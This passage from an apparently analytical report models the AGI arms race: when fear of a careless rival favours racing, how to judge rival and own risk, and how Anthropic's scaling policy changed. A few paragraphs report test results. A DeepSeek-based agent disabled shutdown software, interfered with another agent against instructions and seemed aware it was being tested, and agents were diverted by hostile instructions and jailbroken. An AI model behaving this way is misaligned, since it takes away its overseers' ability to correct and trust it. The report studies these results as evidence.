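Giving the loser a small share of the prize can rule out loss-making deployment when the loss from a catastrophe, C, is low. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) restates Tan's model and finds that such deployment is possible only if aC is greater than IS/(1−2S), where a is the risk of catastrophe, I is the cost of deployment and S is the loser's share. If the loser gets nothing, any risk is enough. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize and deployment costs 1, aC must exceed 0.5, so at a 10% risk C must exceed 5.

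The cancellation depends on the state's payoff from waiting. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a government that holds its fire gets about 0 because nothing happens. Severity then affects only the payoff from striking, so a worse war requires a larger prize to justify a first strike, just as a driver in Chicken needs better odds to stand firm against a worse crash. An AI follower can't get 0 by waiting, because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not. If both could hold back, each would compare leading with a payoff of 0, and a larger C would be a good reason to wait.

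In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time its builders have spent on safety research. But at any given moment, both states have spent the same time and run the same risk, so the time spent affects both payoffs equally.

### A state that would deploy for nothing

Unlike Roussel and colleagues, Tan also publishes a case in which the two sides differ. In that case, a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, and the loser gets nothing. The calculation below extends Tan's to the case where the loser keeps a share.

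If the state leads, the risk is a. If it follows, the rival deploys and the risk is b. The leader's payoff is unchanged, and the follower's becomes

S(1−b)V − bC.

The two catastrophe terms are no longer equal, so subtracting one payoff from the other leaves (b−a)C behind. The state would rather lead once the prize exceeds

V* = [I + (a−b)C] / [(1−S)(1−a) − S(1−b)].

If b is greater than a, this threshold falls as C rises. With a deployment cost of 1, no share for the follower and C = 2, the threshold is 1.11 when both risks are 10% and 0.67 when a = 10% and b = 30%. With those unequal risks, it reaches zero at C = 5, so the state would accept the cost of deploying a system worth nothing to it just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

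Tan calls the extra motive, (b−a)C, the "saviour premium". It follows the general rule that greater severity favours racing when the state's win would remove more risk than the race would add. In Tan's model, the state that deploys first wins, so it cannot provoke its rival and then lose. Greater severity therefore favours racing whenever b is greater than a.

Fear of a careless rival can favour going first both here and in the altered version of the model by Roussel and colleagues, but its effect is far stronger here. With risks of 5% and 30%, each extra unit of severity adds 0.25 to the gain from deploying first, compared with about 0.005 in the close race above. The effects differ in size because the state here can win simply by choosing to, while in the altered model it wins about one time in thirteen.

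Tan uses the result to question the common hope that warning shots, or limited disasters, would frighten governments into cooperating. One of Tan's examples is a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. If such an accident only persuades states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, it does not change a race between equals, and it speeds up a state that thinks it is the safer side.

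But people usually learn other things from an accident as well. Suppose the disaster happens in the state's own programme, and the state raises its estimate of its own risk from 10% to 30%, the same as its rival's. The premium disappears and the threshold rises from 0.67 to 1.43, which is higher than if both sides' risk had been estimated at 10%. The effect of a warning shot therefore depends on whose laboratory it came from and what people learn from it.

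Unequal risks also weaken one of Tan's remedies, the windfall clause. This is an agreement that whoever builds advanced AI will share the gains, so that losing the race is less bad. When both sides are equally dangerous and split the prize equally, no prize is large enough to make a state deploy first, because leading brings no extra reward to cover its cost. With a = 10%, b = 30% and C = 2, the extended formula gives a threshold of 6 for an equal split, much higher than the 0.67 without sharing, so sharing still helps. At C = 5 the threshold is zero however the two sides divide the prize, because the state is trying to keep a dangerous machine out of its rival's hands.

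If each state believes that its own deployment carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other's carries 30%, both will want to deploy first at prizes down to 0.67, though they cannot both be right. Tan warns that a race between two states that each hope to prevent catastrophe raises the danger for everyone, since each deploys before its own safety research is ready.

### When anyone who races can cause the catastrophe

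In the models so far, danger has come only from the winner's system. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), instead has it come from either country accelerating. Two countries each choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below 50%, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe, whoever wins.

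Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%. These numbers are only for illustration. When c is 3, one country's average payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 6 | 1.4 |
| Accelerate | 4.6 | 3 |

The country should do what its rival does, whether that is keeping to baseline or accelerating. Lowering c to 1 raises the value of accelerating alone from 4.6 to 6.6, so the country should then accelerate whatever the rival does. The result depends on whether c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra value a country expects from being more likely to win, which is 1.6 here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 1.6, but when c is above it there are two equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which neither accelerates.

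In this model, fear helps by making a bargain worth keeping, but it gives a country no reason to hold back on its own. In the right-hand column the country loses c in both rows, so accelerating is better by 1.6 at any level of fear. This is Conitzer's candle argument again, and it explains why the RAND model and the model by Roussel and colleagues give different results for a frightened state facing a racing rival. Roussel and colleagues assume that a paused winner brings safety, so a state that stops on its own removes some of the danger. In the RAND model, one accelerating country is enough to do the harm.

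Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and so judge the benefits and risks alike. They list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. Suppose, in an example that is not in their study, that one country believes c is 3 and its rival believes c is 1. The rival will accelerate whatever the frightened country does, so the frightened country accelerates too. One country's fear is therefore not enough to keep the bargain. Even if the frightened country believed c was 100, it would still accelerate, because its payoff would be −94 rather than the −95.6 it would get by holding back.

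*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) gives a full model of players who are unequally afraid. Each player develops its own version of a risky technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past a limit that nobody knows, it ruins everybody. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends on the least restricted version anyone builds. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a parameter α measures how much extra power counts. A technology that is 10% more powerful has about 1.33 times the odds of beating a single rival at α = 3, and about 17 times at α = 30. Losing without a catastrophe is worth nothing, so in this report's terms W is 1.

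Players differ in C, how bad they think catastrophe is compared with winning. Polborn shows that in any stable outcome where players do not randomize, they all choose the same restrictions, however different their fears. If one player is stricter than its rival, its extra restraint does not lower the risk, because the rival's looser restrictions determine the risk. The stricter player is only less likely to win, so it loosens its restrictions until they match. The player who fears catastrophe least has the most to gain by loosening further, so whether a given level of restriction can last depends on that player alone.

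Polborn's worked example lets us calculate the effect. If two players both think catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good (C = 10), the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is 6.7% when α is 3 and about 42% when α is 30. With α at 3, if one player becomes far more frightened and raises C to 100, the chance stays at 6.7% because the other player hasn't changed. If both raise C to 100, it drops to about 0.7%.

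The outcome where everyone drops every restriction is also always stable, because a player whose rival has no restrictions gains no safety by keeping its own. If extra power is decisive enough, that outcome is the only stable one, even among players who care very little about winning.

The frightened player in Polborn's model keeps pace with its rival but does not try to get ahead. Yielding would not make the world safer, and winning would not prevent a catastrophe, because the rival's dangerous version of AI would still exist. This behavior is a puzzle both for those who expect fear to make states yield and for those who expect it to make them race harder. Two such states might look from outside exactly like two states racing out of fear, but more fear on one side would not make that side go faster.

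Polborn recounts a case of extreme fear. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the ocean. His first reaction was that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending the human race, which amounts to giving victory no value compared with the danger. He later said he would stop if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million. Accepting any risk above zero means giving victory some value, and in Polborn's model that is enough to make someone match whatever their rival does.

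Racing for safety's sake therefore makes sense for a careful state only if the danger depends on how careful the winner is, as it does in Tan's model, the one by Roussel and colleagues, and an older one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. If a beaten rival can still finish its own system, the RAND and Polborn models are closer to the truth. Whether a rival could do so depends on the balance of power after the race, and none of the models settles this.

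### Racing at a loss, and entering with care

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the chance of doom rises.

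They find that firms expect to gain from reaching general intelligence only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, reaching it has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda explains why in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. A firm that stays out suffers from the catastrophe too, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's loss-making deployment follows the same logic, but in this model the danger grows with the number of racers. Giving each firm more resources always brings general intelligence sooner, but whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make the race safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

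Crowding has the opposite effect in Polborn's solo paper, where two competitors are the worst case as long as nobody values winning more than survival. With C at 10 and α at 3, adding a third player lowers the chance of catastrophe from 6.7% to about 6.1%, because each player is less likely to win by loosening its restrictions, while a catastrophe would harm it just as much. The two papers share an author but disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. To apply either result to a contest between two states, a government would first have to decide whether rivals divide a fixed stock of resources or each bring their own.

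In the later paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider an option besides racing and yielding. They find that a government project that competes with private firms but puts safety ahead of speed can improve matters in some of the situations they study. According to UChicago Harris, it would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage its private competitors to be more careful. The firms in the model hurry partly because the others are hurrying, so a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly gives the rest a reason to slow down too.

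Whether two states would respond in the same way is uncertain. A government can set up a public project alongside its own firms and also regulate them, but a rival state may see a slow, careful foreign programme as a chance to pull ahead. Still, in the altered race above, a small response would be enough to make pausing safer. The careful state that paused alone, and kept a small chance of winning, faced a total risk of 28.6%, half a percentage point more than if it had raced. If its restraint persuaded the careless side to cut its own risk from 30% to 29%, the total would fall to 27.6%.

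## Judging how careless the rival is

The argument for racing out of fear depends more on b, the rival's risk when left alone, than on any other estimate. In the first worked example, b was 20% and racing added 5 points to the rival's risk. If racing still adds 5 points, it is the safer choice only if b is above 15%. If b is actually 14%, racing increases the danger that the government meant to reduce.

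Nobody can estimate b that precisely, because it is the chance of an accident that has never happened, in a programme that may not exist yet. The relevant programme is whichever of the rival's laboratories would reach advanced AI first if nobody hurried it, and that might be a state project quite unlike the companies outsiders can study now. A government can at least ask what evidence would look different if the rival were careless.

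### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be what a developer does when safety conflicts with speed, for instance whether it has ever held back a finished model because a test went badly. Outsiders seldom see this. The next best evidence is independent testing of whether the developer's models accept shutdown and correction, since loss of control would begin with a model that does not.

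Incident reports are harder to interpret. A company that reports a system getting around its limits has had a failure, but it has also shown that it was looking for failures and was willing to admit them. A company with no reports may have had no failures, or may have had no interest in finding them. A government that only counts incidents will tend to rate the more honest developer as more dangerous.

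A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It is only a promise, but outsiders can notice if the company breaks it. A law constrains companies more than a framework does if the state enforces it, but it bears on b only if it covers loss of control as well as issues like privacy or political content. Officials' attitudes matter most if the state is likely to take over the work in its last stages.

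Published documents are the easiest of these to collect, so they dominate most comparisons between countries.

### Ratings and tests of Chinese developers

The widest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts, including the head of a Beijing institute for AI safety, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and a C is worth 2. The table compares the 2026 scores of the five American-owned companies and the three Chinese ones with their scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

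| Company | Score, Dec 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D− | F | F |
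| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D− | F |

The gap between Anthropic's score and xAI's is about twice the gap between the American companies' average of 1.78 and the Chinese companies' average of 0.74. The averages seem to support the belief that China is the careless side, but a government may learn more from knowing which company would win the race than from knowing which country would.

The size of the gap also depends on what the experts graded. All three Chinese companies fail "risk assessment", which covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check. On "current harms", which covers safety benchmark results, real incidents and military use, Z.ai and Alibaba are one step below OpenAI and Google and well above Meta and xAI. The Chinese companies do worst where the experts had to rely on what companies disclose about their own testing.

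"Existential safety" is the graded category closest to loss of control. The Chinese companies fail there too, as do Meta and xAI, and the best American grade is D+. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit safety strategy and scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. These grades can't be converted into risk estimates, such as 10% for a D+ and 20% for an F.

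None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. Some indicators give companies credit for answering it, reporting to a G7 scheme or signing the European Union's code of practice. A Chinese company could do none of these things and still be careful in its laboratories. The fall in the Chinese scores since December is also hard to interpret, because the institute added two indicators and one reviewer between editions.

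China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a Reuters account of work by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. The firm's researchers looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. They could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only 9 had results at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813. The summary gives no comparable count for American companies, and the researchers acknowledge that the Chinese companies may have tested privately.

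Some private testing is likely, because Chinese law requires it. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The lack of publications therefore does not show that nobody tested anything. But the checks mainly cover a model's output, including politically forbidden content, so a model that passes them may still resist being switched off.

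Independent tests come closer to that question. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model in October 2026. It tested whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and said it had received no money, free computing or special access from the company.

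The model did better than earlier DeepSeek versions in several tests. It still disabled shutdown software in a substantial minority of trials when it was only warned that shutdown was coming, though it almost never did so when explicitly told to allow it. On a long task, it also interfered with another agent's work against instructions. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. These results are better evidence about loss of control than the missing documents are. But Fangcun compared the model with earlier DeepSeek versions, and b matters only relative to the state's own risk.

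In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow hostile instructions that diverted them from their task. The models are now old, and the testers worked for a government competing with China. The tests measured how easily outsiders can misuse or mislead a model, and a model that is easy to misuse may still obey its makers.

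### What Chinese regulators say about loss of control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warned that future systems might gather resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. A second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that can't safely speed up without reliable brakes.

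However, the framework is guidance, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. The companies' promises are similar. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed commitments through an industry alliance to test models before release and set up safety teams, among other measures. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without a framework gained a little credit for signing commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic.

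The institute's experts gave the Chinese companies some credit for the rules they work under but criticised them for leaving everything to the regulator. One called this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced systems. The criticism is fair. Because the companies rely on the regulator, an outside government's estimate of b depends heavily on the regulator's technical ability to oversee advanced AI, which is harder to judge from published documents than any company's policy.

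### How American safety looks from China

Chinese officials tend to complain more about American dominance than American carelessness. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Chinese specialists have criticised American carelessness more directly. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, argued in Time in August 2025 that Americans use China's supposed indifference to safety to excuse their own recklessness. He pointed to China's regulations and its leaders' warnings, and said Washington should take safety as seriously as Beijing does.

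An official in Beijing who wanted to estimate b for the United States would have plenty of evidence. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims, and that the government's cost-cutters targeted most federal AI staff for dismissal in early 2025. American companies have also disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their systems broke into other organisations' computers.

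The same official could also cite American declarations of intent. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese planner could reach the same conclusion as American hawks, from evidence at least as public.

American companies look careless partly because they publish pledges that others can catch them abandoning, and because journalists and courts expose their failures, while Chinese companies look careless partly because they publish so little. Each side can therefore build a case against the other, though from different kinds of evidence.

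### Whether China would go ahead alone

The risk b assumes that the rival will build advanced AI if the state stops. Rendall and colleagues think that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

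Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. DeepSeek was outside the top ten for capability when the Future of Life Institute chose the companies for its latest index, but the institute kept it in because of its sustained investment in superintelligence-level research. A Chinese company can therefore aim at superintelligence even if the Chinese state does not. If the United States stopped, the question would be whether Beijing let such a company carry on, funded it or restrained it.

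To include this doubt in the comparison of risks, let g be the chance that China would build advanced AI if the United States yielded. With b at 20%, yielding carries a risk of g times 20%, while racing in the first example carries 17.5%. If American racing would draw in a reluctant China, racing is safer only if g is above 87.5%. If a reluctant China would stay out regardless, the United States would win unopposed at its own 10% risk, and the threshold falls to 80%. In both cases, an American government would have to be very confident that China would go ahead before racing looked safer.

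Most statements of the argument understate the case for yielding because they usually assume that the rival will go ahead and cover only how careful it would be. China might hold off now and build later, which weakens that case, but a later attempt could draw on years of additional safety research.

Rendall and colleagues add that talk of a race may persuade China to start one. Americans who believed China was racing could then make it true by acting on that belief, and the evidence would seem to show that they had been right all along.

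### Distrust and public support for military AI

Governments may feel pressure from a public that distrusts the rival. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tests a related idea with a survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

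Distrust of China had no detectable link to support for military AI. Across the nine countries, each extra point of trust in China on a seven-point scale was associated with a change of −0.01 in support (95% interval −0.03 to 0.02). No link appeared in any single country, including Taiwan. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, but the differences were small, at 0.04 or 0.05 per point. In Finland, someone with no trust in Russia would on average rate military AI about 0.3 points higher than a similar person with complete trust. The researchers had not planned this breakdown before collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

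One of the main results was that people who saw greater risks in AI, including loss of control and threats to human existence, supported its military use slightly more. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 more support (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12), compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force and 0.45 for seeing AI as beneficial.

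Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may reason as states do in a security dilemma, where one side arms because it expects the other to. People who think AI is powerful and expect other countries to use it may find it dangerous to go without. Or respondents who call AI risky may just consider it important. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. The questions were also about military uses, so they don't show whether anyone wants faster development because they think a rival is careless. Whether people trust a country to "behave responsibly in the world" probably reflects how hostile they think it is at least as much as how careless.

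### Mistakes in estimating the rival's risk

If racing raises the rival's risk by the same amount whatever b is, the comparison of risks depends only on the average of the values a government thinks possible for b. Uncertainty about b therefore favours neither racing nor yielding. But when the evidence is thin, a few bad inferences can move the average a long way.

Secrecy, which is commonly read as a sign of carelessness, is strong evidence of it only where careful laboratories usually publish their safety frameworks. Suppose an American official thinks the leading Chinese laboratory is equally likely to be careful, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or careless, with a 30% risk. The official's estimate of the risk, b, is then 20%. The official now learns that the laboratory has not published a safety framework. If 90% of careful laboratories publish one and only 40% of careless ones do, a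 careless laboratory is six times as likely not to have published, and b rises to about 27%. But if publication is rare, with perhaps 20% of careful laboratories and 5% of careless ones publishing, b rises only to about 21%.

All these percentages are invented, but they show how much the inference depends on local publishing habits. In the first worked example, if the rival's risk under pressure stays 5 points above b, the severity at which the state should race falls from 4.5 to about 1.6 on the first reading, but only to about 3.8 on the second. An official who judges Hangzhou by Californian publishing habits is in effect using the first reading without noticing.

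Treating weak published policy as weak practice is a similar mistake. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Published policy can also make a company look more careful than it is. The institute's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. A government that judged companies by their documents would overrate those that write good ones, which are mostly American.

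Hostility is separate from carelessness. A hostile rival that keeps its AI under control makes losing the race worse, which raises W. If W rises from 0.5 to 1 in the first example and nothing else changes, the gain from racing becomes 0.1 + 0.025C, so the state races even if it has no fear of catastrophe. American allegations that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba help the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny, bear on W but are weak evidence about b. A government that censors chatbots may be especially unwilling to build AI it cannot control.

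An official whose dislike of Beijing raises their estimate of b will describe a wish to win as a concern for safety. The two motives call for different policies. A state that races because its rival is careless should be glad to share its safety research with the rival, or to see it hire better inspectors, while a state that races because its rival is hostile may not want to help at all.

The hardest mistake to avoid is believing whatever justifies one's existing plans. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying about a race with China to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. One safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would lower the estimate of b. For example, an official who counts a missing framework as evidence of carelessness should count a published one as evidence of care. If the official would dismiss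 the published framework as propaganda, the estimate wasn't really based on that evidence.

Soviet officials made this mistake about biological weapons. Richard Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built up a huge programme, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Because they were hiding a programme themselves, they gave little weight to the lack of a visible American one. Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme there.

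## Judging one's own safety if one wins

A government can inspect its own laboratories, read their incident logs and question their engineers, but it cannot do this in a rival's laboratories. Its own risk, a, should therefore be easier to estimate than the rival's, b. But the people who know most about a usually want to keep building. The government also has to estimate p, its chance of winning, because how low a needs to be depends on p.

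### How safe the state has to be

In the first worked example, a rival that wins has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe if the state yields and a 25% risk if the state races. Suppose the state has an even chance of winning the race, and its own risk if it wins is a. The total risk from racing is then a/2 + 12.5%, which is below 20% only if a is below 15%. A state with a 17% risk would therefore raise the total risk from 20% to 21% by racing, even though it is safer than its rival either way.

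If the state has only a one in five chance of winning, the rival's likely win alone contributes 20 percentage points of risk (80% of 25%), and the state's own possible win can only add to that. No value of a makes racing safer than yielding, and the two are equally risky only if the state's laboratory could not lose control.

Rearranged to show how safe the state must be, the earlier condition for racing to lower the total risk is

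a < b − (b′ − b)·(1−p)/p.

The last fraction is the odds against winning, so a state that is unlikely to win must be much safer than its rival to make up for provoking it.

| Chance of winning (p) | Racing is safer only if a is below |
|---|---|
| 80% | 18.75% |
| 50% | 15% |
| One in three | 10% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 20% | no value is low enough |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI will say only that it is "not zero". A 10% risk would pass the test at even odds and fail it at one in four. But these figures are guesses about AI in general, whoever builds it, and a government needs to estimate the risk in its own laboratories in the last months of a close race.

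### Building a lead and spending it

A state that takes more care usually moves more slowly, so lowering a tends to lower p as well. In the best version of the case for racing, the state runs hard early on, while the systems are still fairly harmless, and gets well ahead. It then slows down near the dangerous step and uses its lead to work on safety, so it could be both careful and likely to win.

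Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript. He expected artificial general intelligence as early as 2027 and thought, as Kannegieter (2024) reports in Lawfare, that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. The relevant section, which appears on an Aalborg University reading list, is titled "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety".

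A state that races can be more dangerous than one that yields until it spends its lead on safety. Suppose a state expects to finish seven months ahead of its rival, but the actual gap is normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 12 months. The state then has a 72% chance of winning. If it hurries to the end and runs a 20% risk of catastrophe if it wins, the total risk, including the chance that the rival wins, is 21.4%, which is worse than yielding. If it instead spends six of its seven months on safety work that halves its own risk, its chance of winning drops to 53%, but the total risk falls to 17.0%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much six months of safety work would reduce the risk.

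The size of the lead matters too. If the lead were only two months, the same six months of safety work would cut the state's chance of winning to 37%, and the total risk would be 19.5%, only slightly lower than if it yielded.

Aschenbrenner's own view of the stakes makes the plan harder to carry out. He wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". A government that believes this will find it very hard to give up six months on purpose, since any one of those months might decide the contest. Rendall and colleagues' objection that he took Washington's willingness to slow down for granted is strongest here.

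A state can also lose its lead through theft. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an independent digest, lists Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that American safety efforts will be mostly irrelevant if others steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the leader's system without the leader's precautions.

### How big the American lead is

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, counting from public release. The article adds about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly.

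Much of China's progress comes from closely following the leading American laboratories, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation recovers about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and lose less ground than people expect, because a follower has less to copy when the leader stops producing.

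If that is right, spending a lead reduces the state's chance of winning by less than it seems. In the example, suppose the rival loses three months of progress while the state spends six. The state's chance of winning is then 63% instead of 53%, and the total risk is 15.5%. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, by the article's own account, and a rival that has caught up no longer needs to copy anyone. A seven-month gap between today's models is also weak evidence about who will finish first, which depends on chips, money and discoveries that neither side has made yet. An American government might reasonably put p well above one half, but it would have trouble defending 90%.

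### Whether a company will promise to spend its lead

No state has yet had to decide whether to give up some of its lead in advanced AI for safety. Some companies have, and Anthropic has explained its reasoning at the greatest length.

Anthropic's stated reason for working at the frontier differs from Aschenbrenner's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, and that a careful company at the front can pull others up to its standards. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He hopes to make rivals safer, which would lower b and b′, whereas Aschenbrenner hopes to beat them. But Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he too wants to beat some rivals. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

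The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the large laboratories, thinks the concession gives away too much. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws others into both races. He thinks even the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are woefully inadequate, which would make the bargain a bad one. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place.

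Anthropic's written promises changed in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. What competitors did made no difference. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, one that could squeeze two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay as long as it needs to contain the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
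- Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it can match them.

In the policy, Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor. Its reasoning closely matches the argument for racing out of fear. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

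Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post on the day of the change. It said that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that some safeguards the old policy might later have required were probably beyond any single company. According to a RAND report cited in the post, one level of security against theft is "currently not possible". An executive told Time more bluntly that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

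Many outsiders took this as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep. Anthropic has since softened the wording without adding any obligation. In April it stated more clearly that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and in a July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it said that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises do not cover.

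The gap in the promise is defensible if the aim is to reduce total risk. But a company also has the most to lose commercially by stopping when the race is close, so an outsider cannot tell whether it carried on to reduce total risk or to protect its business. The new policy offers a partial remedy. If the company justifies going ahead by comparing its risks with those of others, it must publish the comparison and get approval from both its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

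The condition about a lead may rarely apply. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. The United States could therefore have a useful lead over China while no American company had one over its domestic rivals. Each company could truthfully say that stopping alone would put it behind. To use the national lead, the government would have to slow all of them together, so a planner who counts on that lead should ask whether the government has the legal authority and the will to do so.

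### Whether leads get spent

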